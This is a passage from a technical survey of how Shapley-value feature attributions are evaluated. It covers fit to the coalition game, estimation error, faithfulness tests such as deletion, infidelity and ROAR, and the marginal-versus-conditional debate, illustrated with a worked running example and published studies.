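Efficiency holds exactly in all three games, but by R² the conditional attributions reproduce the coalition values much less well than the others. But the squared errors add up to 4.00 for the zero baseline and 3.96 for the conditional formulation, so the two errors are almost the same size in units of the model's output. The R² values differ because the zero-baseline values range from 0 to 6 and the conditional ones only from 3 to 6. Comparisons of formulations by R² should therefore report the raw error as well.

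### Interactions in the model and dependence in the data

The misfit under the zero baseline comes entirely from the term 2·x1·x3, which adds 2 when both features are present and nothing when only one is. The Shapley formula splits this 2 equally between the features, so g(S) is 1 too high for every coalition that contains exactly one of them. The marginal formulation has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its background sets each feature to 1 in half the cases, so the extra effect of having both present is only 0.5, and the errors are 0.25.

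Dependence between features can produce a misfit even when the model has no interactions. Suppose we change the model to 4·x1 + x3 and keep the same data. The marginal attributions then reproduce every coalition exactly, with an R² of 1. In the conditional game, x1 alone adds 2 to the expected output and x2 alone adds 1.6, but together they add only 2, because x2 adds no information once x1 is known. No pair of fixed numbers can describe two features that largely replace each other, and the R² is −0.07. R² can be negative even for exact attributions because the fit has to pass through the empty and full coalitions, so it can do worse than a constant over the coalitions in between.

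R² is a single number for the whole game and doesn't identify the features responsible for a misfit. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) provides a diagnostic for each feature. It represents the game as a cube with a coalition at each corner, where each edge adds one feature and carries the resulting change in v. For feature i, the method keeps the changes on i's edges, sets all the others to zero, and finds the game whose changes are closest to this pattern in the least-squares sense. In that game, the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one is the Shapley attribution of i. The residual is the difference between the pattern and that game's changes, with one number per edge.

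A feature's residual is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount to every coalition. In the running example, x2 has a zero residual under the baseline and marginal formulations because it never adds anything. Under the conditional formulation, it adds 2 to the empty coalition and nothing to {x1}, so its residual is nonzero.

Kumar and colleagues prove that if the model is a sum of one function of feature i and another function of the remaining features, the residual of i is zero under the marginal formulation. The conditional formulation also requires i to be independent of the remaining features. Their example is the model x1 + 3·x2 with two normally distributed features whose correlation is α. For the input (1, 1), the conditional attributions are 1 + α and 3 − α, which move away from the model's coefficients of 1 and 3 as the correlation grows. Both residuals have length 2α.

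Residuals can also reveal a large effect behind a small attribution. Kumar and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. For one input, the average prediction is 0.24. It rises to 0.40 when only the light level is known and to 0.25 when only the hour is known, but falls to 0.01 when both are known. Light therefore adds 0.16 when it is added first and subtracts 0.24 when it is added second, and its attribution is the average of the two, −0.04. A reader would take light to be nearly irrelevant, although knowing it changes the prediction substantially in either order. The partial sums are 0.20 for light alone and 0.05 for the hour alone, which are half and a fifth of the true values, and the R² is about −6.

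Computing the residuals requires the value of every coalition, which limits them to about 20 or 30 features. The researchers also leave open whether people would make better decisions with them, since the residuals may be as hard to understand as the attributions.

### Adding terms for groups of features

Tsai and colleagues reduce the misfit by adding a term to the same regression for every group of up to ℓ features, with the kernel weights unchanged. They prove that the kernel weights are the only ones for which the solution satisfies the natural extensions of the four Shapley axioms. When ℓ = 1, the solution is the ordinary Shapley values.

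In the running example, pair terms are enough to reproduce the baseline and marginal games exactly. The baseline explanation becomes 4 for x1 and 2 for the pair x1 and x3, which are the model's coefficients. In the conditional game, R² rises from 0.24 to 0.995. The largest pair term is −2.2, for x1 and x2, and reflects how much these two features duplicate each other.

An example from Tsai and colleagues shows how much information single-feature attributions can lose. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and friction between each pair reduces the group's output by 0.2. The full group then produces 11 − 55·0.2 = 0. By symmetry and efficiency, every Shapley value is zero, even though a group of five produces 3. Adding terms for pairs gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the example. However, pair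 terms make the explanation much longer. With 22 features, there are 231 pairs in addition to the 22 single terms.

### A high R² does not vouch for the attributions

Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, report the same kernel-weighted R² as "faithfulness". The name follows *Faith-Shap*, where being faithful means approximating the value function. It can be confused with the removal tests that other researchers use to check whether attributions reflect what the model uses. With pair terms, the conditional explanation above has an R² of 0.995 but still credits x2, which the model ignores.

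*OperatorSHAP* explains networks that simulate physical systems, treating the cells of a grid as the players. For a shallow-water simulation with 64 cells, its attributions have a median correlation of 0.996 with a reference that takes far more computation, but the median R² of their fit to the game is only 0.570. The R² is low because the game is not close to additive, even though the estimates are very good.

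R² can also be high when the attributions are inaccurate. For a one-dimensional fluid equation with 256 cells, a sampling method called RegressionMSR has a median R² of 0.944, although its attributions correlate with the reference at only 0.596. The kernel weights probably explain much of this. With 256 players, almost two thirds of the weight falls on coalitions that contain at most 25 players or lack at most 25. The values of these coalitions tend to lie near v(∅) or v(N), and attributions with roughly the right total will come close to both, even if they divide that total badly among the players.

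### Errors in the estimate

So far the running example has used exact attributions, which require all 2^d coalition values. KernelSHAP solves the same regression on a random sample of coalitions. Covert and Lee's *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) splits the sampling error into bias, which would remain after averaging many runs, and variance, which would average out. In their experiments, the error was almost entirely variance. They also derived a provably unbiased version, but its variance was considerably higher, so the original is still the better choice for a single run.

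Fidelity depends heavily on the number of features. Stiller and colleagues gave KernelSHAP 1,024 model evaluations for 64 or 256 cells and 2,048 for 1,024 cells. On the fluid equation, the median correlation with the reference was 0.999 for 64 cells, 0.946 for 256 and 0.050 for 1,024. With 1,024 cells, the estimates were practically noise, with an R² of −2.5.

Sampling more coalitions does not correct errors in the coalition values. Under the conditional formulation, an analyst has to estimate these values too, for example by training a regression model under squared loss to predict f(x) from the features in S alone. The model's prediction approximates v(S). Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, did this with TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables that can make predictions for a new table without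 further training. They evaluated every coalition, so coalition sampling added no error.

In simulations with eight normally distributed features, the researchers compared the estimates with the true conditional attributions. Methods that assumed a normal distribution did best, but their accuracy fell markedly when the researchers switched to a different distribution. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods.

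For real data, where the true values are unknown, Olsen and Christensen used the average squared difference between the prediction f(x) and the estimated v(S), over all intermediate coalitions and test cases. Even the true conditional expectation would not bring this average to zero, because the features in a coalition don't fully determine the prediction. The measure can therefore rank methods on one dataset but doesn't give their absolute error. On a dataset of abalone measurements, where the average correlation between features is 0.89, the measure was 8.68 for a method that treats the features as independent and about 1.14 for TabPFN. The first method does badly here because it computes marginal values instead of conditional ones.

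TabPFN was weaker when the model being explained was not smooth. The researchers call the difference slight, but on the wine data, where the model was a random forest, TabPFN's best score was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for a random-forest regression (lower is better). They recommend estimating v(S) with the same kind of model as the one being explained.

### Amortisers and the efficiency constraint

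Amortisers add another layer of approximation. An amortiser learns to produce its estimated attributions φ̂(x) by minimising the Shapley regression averaged over the data:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Bigl[v_x(S)-v_x(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_{i,\theta}(x)\Bigr]^2$$

Training the network requires only a few coalition values per input, not exact attributions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used four coalitions per input at a time.

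The way an amortiser handles efficiency affects its accuracy. If we drop the efficiency constraint from the regression and fit the six intermediate coalitions of the conditional game, we get (1.97, 1.42, 1.17), which sums to 4.56 instead of 3.5. *OperatorSHAP* corrects the total afterwards by spreading the discrepancy evenly over the players. In this example, subtracting 0.35 from each attribution restores the exact values (1.62, 1.07, 0.82).

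A penalty only partly corrects the total. Adding one to the mean squared error over these six coalitions, with the weight of 0.1 that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used, would give a total of 4.28. In the marginal game, the same penalty would give 3.28, much closer to 3.5. The actual amortisers may behave differently, but the example shows that the same training procedure can produce larger errors under one formulation than under another.

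### Are the differences between formulations real?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained amortisers for all eight formulations so that differences in estimation would not distort the comparison. They checked each amortiser against KernelSHAP run with many samples and the same value function, using two measures. Attribution error is the mean squared difference between the amortised and reference attributions. Recall@k is the share of the reference's k most influential features that are also in the amortiser's top k. Attribution error depends on the scale of the model's output, so they report each formulation's average rank on this measure, where lower is better.

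| Formulation | Attribution error (mean rank) | Recall@1 | Recall@3 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 3.41 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Mean baseline | 3.46 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Uniform | 5.00 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Marginal | 3.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Joint-marginal | 3.15 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Conditional | 6.24 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual | 7.46 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
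| Filtered | 3.73 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Recall@5 scores look better than they are because random choices can also score well. One of the five datasets has only six features, so choosing five at random would give a recall of 0.83 there. Across all five datasets, random choice would average about 0.38 for recall@5 but 0.08 for recall@1, so the recall@1 column is more informative.

The researchers conclude from these results that amortisation is accurate, so the differences they observe between formulations are not artefacts of approximation. This is reasonable for the zero baseline and the filtered formulation. Both have a recall@1 of 0.90, so a large difference between them is unlikely to come from the amortisers. The conclusion is much less convincing for the conditional and counterfactual formulations, whose amortisers pick a different top feature from the reference in 37% and 47% of cases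 respectively. The researchers computed their other metrics from the amortised attributions and showed those attributions to the analysts in their study, so a poor score for the conditional formulation could be partly due to its amortiser.

Recall can be low even when the numerical error is small. In the running example, the top two marginal attributions are 2.75 and 0.75, while the top two conditional ones are 1.62 and 1.07, so a smaller error can swap the conditional pair. But the conditional and counterfactual formulations also have the two worst ranks for attribution error, so closely spaced attributions probably don't fully explain their low recall.

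The KernelSHAP reference is still an estimate, even with many samples. For the conditional formulation, it also relies on the study's approximation of the conditional distribution, which gives more weight to background rows close to the input. If that approximation is poor, the amortiser and the reference will share the error, and recall could still be high.

A direct test would be to compute the other metrics from exact attributions and see whether the differences between formulations persist. The maternal-health dataset has six features, so it has only 64 coalitions. With 100 background rows, an exact explanation takes at most 6,400 model evaluations for each of the study's 101 test cases.

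## Faithfulness: whether the attributions reflect what the model uses

An explanation can reproduce its game almost perfectly and still credit a feature that the model ignores, as the conditional explanation with pair terms did. Faithfulness tests are meant to catch such errors. Most models are too complicated for us to see directly which features matter, so the usual approach is to change the input and compare the resulting change in output with the attributions.

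### Deleting features in order of attribution

The deletion test starts by sorting the features from the highest attribution to the lowest. The tester replaces the first feature's value with a stand-in for its absence and records the output, then replaces the second feature as well, and continues until no original values remain. If the attributions are right, the output should drop early, so a low average over the steps is a good score. The insertion test starts with every feature absent and restores them in the same order, so a quick rise is good. Two measures from language processing each use a single point from these output curves. Sarpong and Commey call them comprehensiveness, which is the drop after deleting the top few features, and sufficiency, which is the drop when only those few remain.

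These tests use only the ranking, so attributions of (5, 0, 1) and (100, 0, 1) get the same score. Ranking by absolute size can also lower the score of a correct explanation, because deleting a feature with a large negative attribution early raises the output.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues track the model's uncertainty instead of its output. They measure uncertainty by the entropy H of the predicted probabilities, which for two classes is highest at 50% each. With x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the input after deleting the top k features, their score is

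$$1-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{H(x^{(k)})-H(x^{(0)})}{H(x^{(d)})-H(x^{(0)})}$$

Each fraction is the share of the total change in entropy that has happened by step k. If the entire change happens at the first deletion, the score is 0, which is ideal.

Entropy does not distinguish a confident "yes" from a confident "no", which can make the score misleading. Suppose a fraud model with two features gives a case a fraud probability of 0.95. Deleting a warning flag lowers this to 0.05, deleting the transaction amount lowers it to 0.80, and deleting both gives 0.50. The flag matters more. But 0.05 and 0.95 have the same entropy, so an explanation that ranks the flag first gets no credit for the first step and scores 0.50. An explanation that ranks the amount first gets a better (lower) score of 0.19.

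The meaning of the score also depends on how the model's entropy changes as features are removed. If the model starts out unsure and becomes more confident, the denominator is negative, and explanations get better scores when their top features made the model uncertain. If the starting and final entropies are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the score can take almost any value.

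### The test has its own way of removing features

A deletion test must choose what replaces each deleted feature, and the formulations of Shapley attribution differ in this same choice. The choice matters in the running example, where the marginal attributions (2.75, 0, 0.75) give the deletion order x1, x3, x2, and the conditional attributions (1.62, 1.07, 0.82) give x1, x2, x3. The table of coalition values in the first section gives the expected output after each deletion.

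| Order of deletion | Outputs, marginal removal | Mean | Outputs, conditional removal | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x3, x2 (marginal attributions) | 3, 2.5, 2.5 | **2.67** | 5.4, 4.5, 2.5 | 4.13 |
| x1, x2, x3 (conditional attributions) | 3, 3, 2.5 | 2.83 | 5.4, 3, 2.5 | **3.63** |

Each explanation scores best on the deletion test that uses its own method of removing features. The whole difference in scores comes from the second deletion. Once x1 and x3 have been removed, only x2 = 1 remains. Under marginal removal, x2 has no effect, so the output is already at the average of 2.5. Under conditional removal, x2 = 1 implies that x1 is probably also 1, so the expected output stays at 4.5 until x2 is removed.

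A third removal rule, setting deleted features to zero, cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both orders delete x1 first and the output is 0 from then on.

A comparison of formulations on a single deletion test therefore partly measures how close each value function is to the test's removal rule. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight formulations and find that the zero baseline has the best deletion score. This would be unsurprising if their test replaced deleted features with zeros, but they do not report what replacement they used.

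Testing each formulation with its own removal rule avoids this handicap, but the resulting scores can't be compared. The 2.67 and 3.63 in the table are averages of different quantities. Each is also the lowest score that any of the six possible orders could achieve under its rule, so the two explanations tie relative to what was possible. This would be a reasonable way to check an estimator, but not to choose between formulations.

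An explanation can score worse than another even when the test uses the same removal rule as the explanation. In the insertion test with conditional removal, the marginal ranking produces outputs of 5, 6 and 6, while the conditional ranking produces 5, 5 and 6. The conditional ranking scores lower because it inserts x2 right after x1, when adding x2 doesn't change the output. A study that reported only deletion could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about these two explanations from a study that reported only insertion.

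### Comparing the sizes of the attributions

Two other tests take the magnitudes into account. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation. They fix a subset size, draw random subsets of that size, set the features in each subset to a reference value, and record how far the output falls. The score is the correlation, over subsets, between the fall in output and the sum of the attributions in the subset:

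$$\mu_F=\operatorname*{corr}_{S:\,|S|=k}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\;\; f(x)-f\bigl(x_{[x_S=\bar x_S]}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here S is the set of features to remove and x̄ is the reference input. Bhatt and colleagues mention several choices of reference: an input for which the output is near zero, the mean of the training data, or values from a generative model. They also warn that a random sample of subsets may give an inaccurate estimate.

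The correlation depends on the relative sizes of the attributions, not their absolute sizes. Doubling every attribution leaves it unchanged. Adding 100 to every attribution also leaves it unchanged, because all the subsets are the same size. Attributions that badly violate efficiency can therefore get a perfect score.

The subset size affects the result as much as the removal rule does. The next table applies the correlation to the running example, using marginal or conditional removal instead of a single reference input. There are only three subsets of each size, so the numbers only illustrate how the test behaves.

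| Removal rule | Features removed at a time | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | One | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Marginal | Two | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Conditional | One | 0.37 | −0.19 |
| Conditional | Two | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The conditional attributions have a negative correlation on a test that removes features by the same rule the attributions use. Removing only x1 lowers the expected output by 0.6, because x2 largely substitutes for it. Removing x3, which has no substitute, lowers it by 1. x3 is therefore the most important feature on the test, but it has the lowest rank in the attributions. When the test removes two features at a time, it can remove x1 and x2 together, which lowers the output by 3, and the correlation rises to 0.88. When features are strongly related, removing them one at a time will underestimate the importance of the group.

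Infidelity, a measure that Sarpong and Commey trace to Yeh and colleagues, also penalises errors in absolute size. The tester subtracts a random perturbation I from the input and compares the actual change in output with the change that the attributions predict:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

In this formula, φ is the change in output per unit of each feature. In the running example with a zero reference, removing a feature lowers its value by 1, so φ equals an ordinary attribution.

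For any choice of perturbations, the attributions with the lowest infidelity are the solution of a least-squares problem. As Sarpong and Commey report, it can be written explicitly as

$$\phi^*=\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr]$$

Each choice of perturbations thus has its own winner. For the input (1, 1, 1), the running example gives the following winners.

| Perturbation | Attributions with the lowest infidelity |
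|---|---|
| Set one feature to zero, chosen at random | (6, 0, 2) |
| Add independent noise with mean zero to every feature | (6, 0, 2) |
| Set a random subset to zero, all subsets equally likely | (5.25, 0.25, 1.25) |
| Set a random subset to zero, with the Shapley kernel weights | (5, 0, 1) |

The last row contains the zero-baseline Shapley values. This follows from the regression in the previous section, which constrains the attributions to sum to 6. With that total fixed, the error in predicting the loss from removing a set of features equals the error in predicting the value of the remaining features, apart from the sign. Infidelity under these perturbations is therefore the error used to compute the weighted R², and Shapley values minimise it by construction.

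In the third row, where subsets are equally likely, the best possible score requires an attribution of 0.25 for x2, which the model ignores. No additive explanation can capture the interaction between x1 and x3 exactly, and giving x2 a little credit slightly reduces the average error. Low infidelity is evidence that the attributions predict the effects of the chosen perturbations, but it doesn't show that the model uses the credited features.

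### Retraining the model without the deleted features

All of these tests can produce off-manifold inputs, which are unlike anything in the model's training data. If the output falls after a deletion, the cause may be the feature's importance or just the unfamiliar input. Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy from Hooker and colleagues called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester masks the top-ranked features throughout the dataset, trains a new model on the masked data, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after masking features at random. If the attributions are good, masking the top-ranked features should reduce accuracy more. The companion test, KAR ("keep and retrain"), masks everything except the top-ranked features, and accuracy should then stay high. Both tests use only the ranking, and both take a lot of computation because every point on the curve requires training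 a new model.

Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible criteria because it controls for the shift in the data. But the new model can use features that the original did not. Suppose the labels in the running example are the outputs of f and every row uses the same ranking. Deleting the top two marginal features, x1 and x3, leaves x2, and the best new model explains 59% of the variance in the labels. Deleting the top two conditional features, x1 and x2, leaves only x3, and the figure drops to 4%. The conditional ranking scores much higher on ROAR because its top two features include both x1 and its substitute, x2.

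This is because a new model trained under squared loss approximates the conditional value function, like the regression estimates in the previous section. ROAR is therefore close to a deletion test with conditional removal, averaged over the dataset. KAR gives the opposite result here, as insertion did, because the top two marginal features explain all of the variance, while the top two conditional ones explain 93%.

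ROAR is a good test of which features carry information about the labels. Realistic data is not enough to show what one particular model uses, because ROAR replaces the model under test with a retrained one.

 

### When the test repeats the calculation

A test can also be too similar to the attributions it checks. Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini R. M. (2026), in *FairFRESH*, built a system that recommends food to households, and explained its recommendations with Shapley values. The players are five components: taste, pantry contents, retrieved dietary evidence, popularity and a fairness rule. To measure faithfulness, they removed each component from the full system and correlated the loss in utility with the component's attribution. This test is Bhatt and colleagues' correlation with one player removed at a time. Over 500 households, the correlation was 0.763 for Shapley values and 0.597 for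 Banzhaf values.

Sathvik and colleagues point out that the test removes components in the same way as the value function, so it shows only agreement with the system's own removal behaviour, not a stronger kind of causal faithfulness. The test also measures a quantity that is already part of the attribution. With five players, each attribution is an average of 16 differences between coalition values, and the loss that the test measures is one of them, with a weight of 1/5 in the Shapley formula and 1/16 in the Banzhaf formula.

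If all the coalition values were independent random numbers, the correlation over many households would still be about 0.61 for Shapley values and 0.25 for Banzhaf values. Real coalition values are not random, so these figures are not exact baselines for the study, but they suggest that much of the 0.763 comes from the shared term, and that Shapley values may score higher than Banzhaf values because they give that term more weight.

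### Models with a known mechanism

A more independent test requires a model whose workings are known. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley attribution depends on both its coefficient and how far its value is from the feature's average. A feature with a large coefficient therefore correctly gets zero when its value is average, so attributions shouldn't be checked against the coefficients alone. The reference values must use the same baseline as the attributions.

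Another option is to plant a rule in the training data and check whether the attributions find it, but this assumes that the model learned the rule. In *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a network trained on synthetic images reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, although those in the centre were equally informative. An attribution method that correctly attributed nothing to the central objects would have failed the test. Sarpong and Commey describe a safer procedure for text classifiers, in which researchers insert known shortcut words, verify that the trained model relies on them, and only then check the attributions.

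Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand instead of training it. Their main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. It receives an image with patches of several colours, counts the pixels of each colour, and outputs the most common colour. Pixels of that colour contribute positively to the output and pixels of the other patch colours contribute negatively, so the researchers know which pixels are relevant and the sign of each contribution.

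Deep SHAP, the layer-by-layer approximation of Shapley values, passed the test when its attributions were scored without regard to sign. It failed when positive and negative contributions were scored separately, because it gave pixels of the same colour a mixture of positive and negative attributions. The experiment did not include exact Shapley values, so these errors may come from the approximation. The reference input also affected the results for Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Both passed when the reference was the image's true background colour, (20, 20, 20), and failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0), which looks almost the same.

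Zhang and colleagues used the same setup to test three removal-based measures. They ranked the attribution methods by each measure and by agreement with the known answer, then correlated the rankings. They did this for two versions of the network. One ignores any colour it was not designed for, and the other reacts to such colours unpredictably, as a trained network might.

| Measure | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts unpredictably |
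|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N, a close relative of the faithfulness correlation, did best in both versions. The insertion ranking was only moderately related to the truth before the network behaved erratically on unfamiliar inputs, and unrelated to it afterward. The comparison covers few methods and one kind of image task, so the exact correlations are not very reliable. But they drop in every row, as one would expect if off-manifold inputs distort removal tests.

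### Interventions inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) intervened on the internal features of a trained model, the early language model GPT-2 Small. They obtained 32,768 features from a middle layer using a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained two classifiers, or probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to attribute the probes' outputs to the features. Then they increased each of 116 features in turn and measured how far the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifted.

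They evaluated importance and direction separately. For importance, the correlation between the size of the attribution and the size of the effect was 0.256 for the linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network, both statistically significant. For direction, which takes the sign into account, the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, and neither was significant. SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed much better with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that their attributions are correct.

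These results are weaker evidence against Shapley attributions than they first appear, because SHAP explained the probes while the interventions measured the language model. The attributions were exact for the linear probe, so any mismatch there must come from differences between the probe and the language model or from how the researchers summarised the attributions.

The researchers averaged each feature's signed attribution over 2,000 reviews, which could by itself explain the result for direction. For a linear probe, this average is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean in those reviews and its mean in the 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same dataset, so the expected difference is zero, and its sign in any one experiment is mostly due to chance. The probe's weights, which involve no such averaging, had a correlation of 0.410 with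 the direction of the effects.

Attributions for single reviews avoid this problem and predicted direction better than the averages did. Among active features, however, the correlations were only 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural probe.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a sentiment clause, the attributions distinguished the affected features from others fairly well, with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the score was 0.520. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features. The choice of reference may also contribute, because most of these features are inactive in most reviews, so a feature that the deletion switches off differs little from the reference and gets an attribution near zero.

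### Can an irrelevant feature outrank a relevant one?

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue in *The Explanation Game* that even exact Shapley attributions can misrepresent what decides a prediction. They call a set of features sufficient if holding those features at their actual values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any of its features were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

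One of their examples is a model with two binary features. The model returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it returns −2 if x2 = 0 and 2 if x2 = 1. (This is one member of a family of such models they give.) For the input (1, 1), x1 alone determines the output and x2 is irrelevant. But if all four inputs are equally likely, the Shapley attributions are 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2.

The attribution is zero because x1's contributions cancel. Fixing x1 first raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, but fixing it after x2 = 1 lowers the average from 1.5 to 1. In a second example with four features, the two that are sufficient together get 0, and the two irrelevant ones get −0.042 and −0.208.

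Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional formulations give the same attributions, so choosing between them does not help. A fixed baseline may not help either. With (0, 0) as the reference, the first example gives x1 an attribution of 1 and x2 an attribution of 2.

Neither example violates the dummy axiom, since the model does use x2 when x1 = 0. The attributions explain the difference between this prediction and the average, which includes cases where x2 matters. However, the model did use x1 even though its attribution is zero, so the common reading of a zero as "the model did not use this feature" is wrong here.

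The critics, Marques-Silva and colleagues, attribute the problem entirely to the value function, not the Shapley formula. They propose a different value function, in which v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they are not. Adding an irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so its attribution is always zero. The attributions become (1, 0) in the first example and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) in the second.

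This solves the intended problem but discards the size of each feature's effect. In the running example, x1 and x3 together are sufficient for the output of 6, and neither is sufficient alone, so the new attributions are (0.5, 0, 0.5). Switching off x1 lowers the output by 6 and switching off x3 lowers it by only 2, yet they get equal credit. The definition also lets the user treat similar outputs as the same prediction. If outputs within 2 of each other count as similar, x1 is sufficient alone and the attributions become (1, 0, 0). The attributions therefore depend on the user's tolerance, somewhat as attributions elsewhere depend on the choice of background distribution.

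Marques-Silva and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, checks sufficiency against a sample of inputs, because checking every possible input is rarely feasible. They compared its rankings with those of the standard SHAP software, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top few features. The mean overlap was 0.84 on a flower dataset with four features, 0.37 on an income dataset and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all of their tests.

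That conclusion assumes that nuSHAP's rankings are correct. When sufficiency is checked on a sample, a set of features counts as sufficient if no sampled input contradicts it. The digit images have 784 pixels and the samples contained about 2,900 images on average, so many small sets of pixels could pass this check without determining the model's output. The researchers acknowledge that sample-based explanations are accurate for the data but may not fully reflect the model. The low overlap shows that the two value functions produce different rankings, but deciding which is more faithful would require a model whose mechanism is known.

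## Truthfulness: agreement with the data and with expert knowledge

We could know exactly how a model works and still not know whether it is right about the world. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) mention a case where a watermark on the images correlated with the correct answer, so a classifier could rely on the watermark instead of the object. An attribution that gives the watermark most of the credit is faithful to a classifier that does this, but false as an account of how to recognise the object.

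Oliveira e Silva and colleagues define truthfulness as a connection to "domain reality and expert priors", which combines two targets. Experts can be wrong about their domain, so an attribution may match the process that generated the data and still surprise them. In the watermark example, the attribution conflicts with the experts' knowledge because the model is at fault, and this conflict makes the explanation useful. Adjusting the explanation method to satisfy the experts would hide the fault.

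The data-generating process does not determine a single correct attribution either, because a feature can carry information about an outcome without causing it. Suppose the outcomes in the running example equal f, and only x1 and x3 cause them. On its own, x2 still predicts the outcome far better than x3 does, as in the ROAR example. The conditional attributions rank x2 above x3, which is correct if attributions should reflect how informative each feature is about the outcome. The marginal attributions reverse that order, as they should if the goal is to identify causes.

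### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gave the dispute over the two formulations its usual name. The paper argues that neither is better in general, and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to know about a particular model or about the relationships in the data.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reject this kind of compromise and defend the marginal formulation. They distinguish a person's real features from the inputs to the model. The income and savings inputs are separate causes of the output, so setting one does not change the other's distribution, as the marginal formulation assumes. The marginal formulation therefore requires no knowledge of how a person's actual income and savings affect each other.

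On this view, the marginal formulation is the right quantity, whereas Lundberg and Lee presented it as a rough substitute for the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues warn that researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately are making it worse. They object to conditioning mainly because it can credit a feature the model ignores, as it does with x2 in the running example.

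The researchers they had in mind include Aas, Jullum and Løland, who worked out several ways to estimate the conditional distribution. Frye and colleagues also favoured conditioning. As Chen and colleagues report, they objected that the marginal formulation evaluates the model on impossible data points. The case for conditioning goes further than avoiding such inputs, though. Suppose a model is perfectly accurate, in the sense that f(x) is the expected value of the target Y for every input that occurs. Then

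$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S=x_S]$$

and the model has dropped out of the value function. Every perfectly accurate model gets the same attributions, whichever of two interchangeable features it happens to use. That is what a scientist would want, because the model is only a tool for studying something else and many other models would fit equally well.

The truthfulness of conditional attributions depends on the model and the data. Any errors the model makes remain in the attributions. If the watermark is correlated with the correct answer throughout the dataset, an accurate model's conditional attributions will assign it importance. These attributions are true to the data but misleading about images from elsewhere.

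Chen and colleagues support their position with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, replaced up to ten of them in that order with their average values, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was guaranteed, as the researchers' own account of the linear case implies. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, and a feature's marginal attribution in a linear function is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is set to its average. The experiment confirms that marginal attributions describe how the model's output changes, but it can't show that an applicant who made these changes would be less likely to default.

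The second experiment used real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients. The researchers picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes up to each position in the list.

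This happens because a Lasso tends to keep only some of the genes in a correlated group. If it drops the causal gene, the marginal formulation gives that gene zero attribution, while the conditional formulation still gives it some. Replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, also helped the marginal attributions recover more causal genes. The two remedies worked about equally well, but estimating the conditional attributions took six hours, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

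### A feature that helps without being informative

In the gene simulation the features cause the target. Conditional attributions look much less truthful when the target helps to cause the features. Let Z and N be independent standard normal variables, and let

x1 = Z + N, x2 = N, f = x1 − x2.

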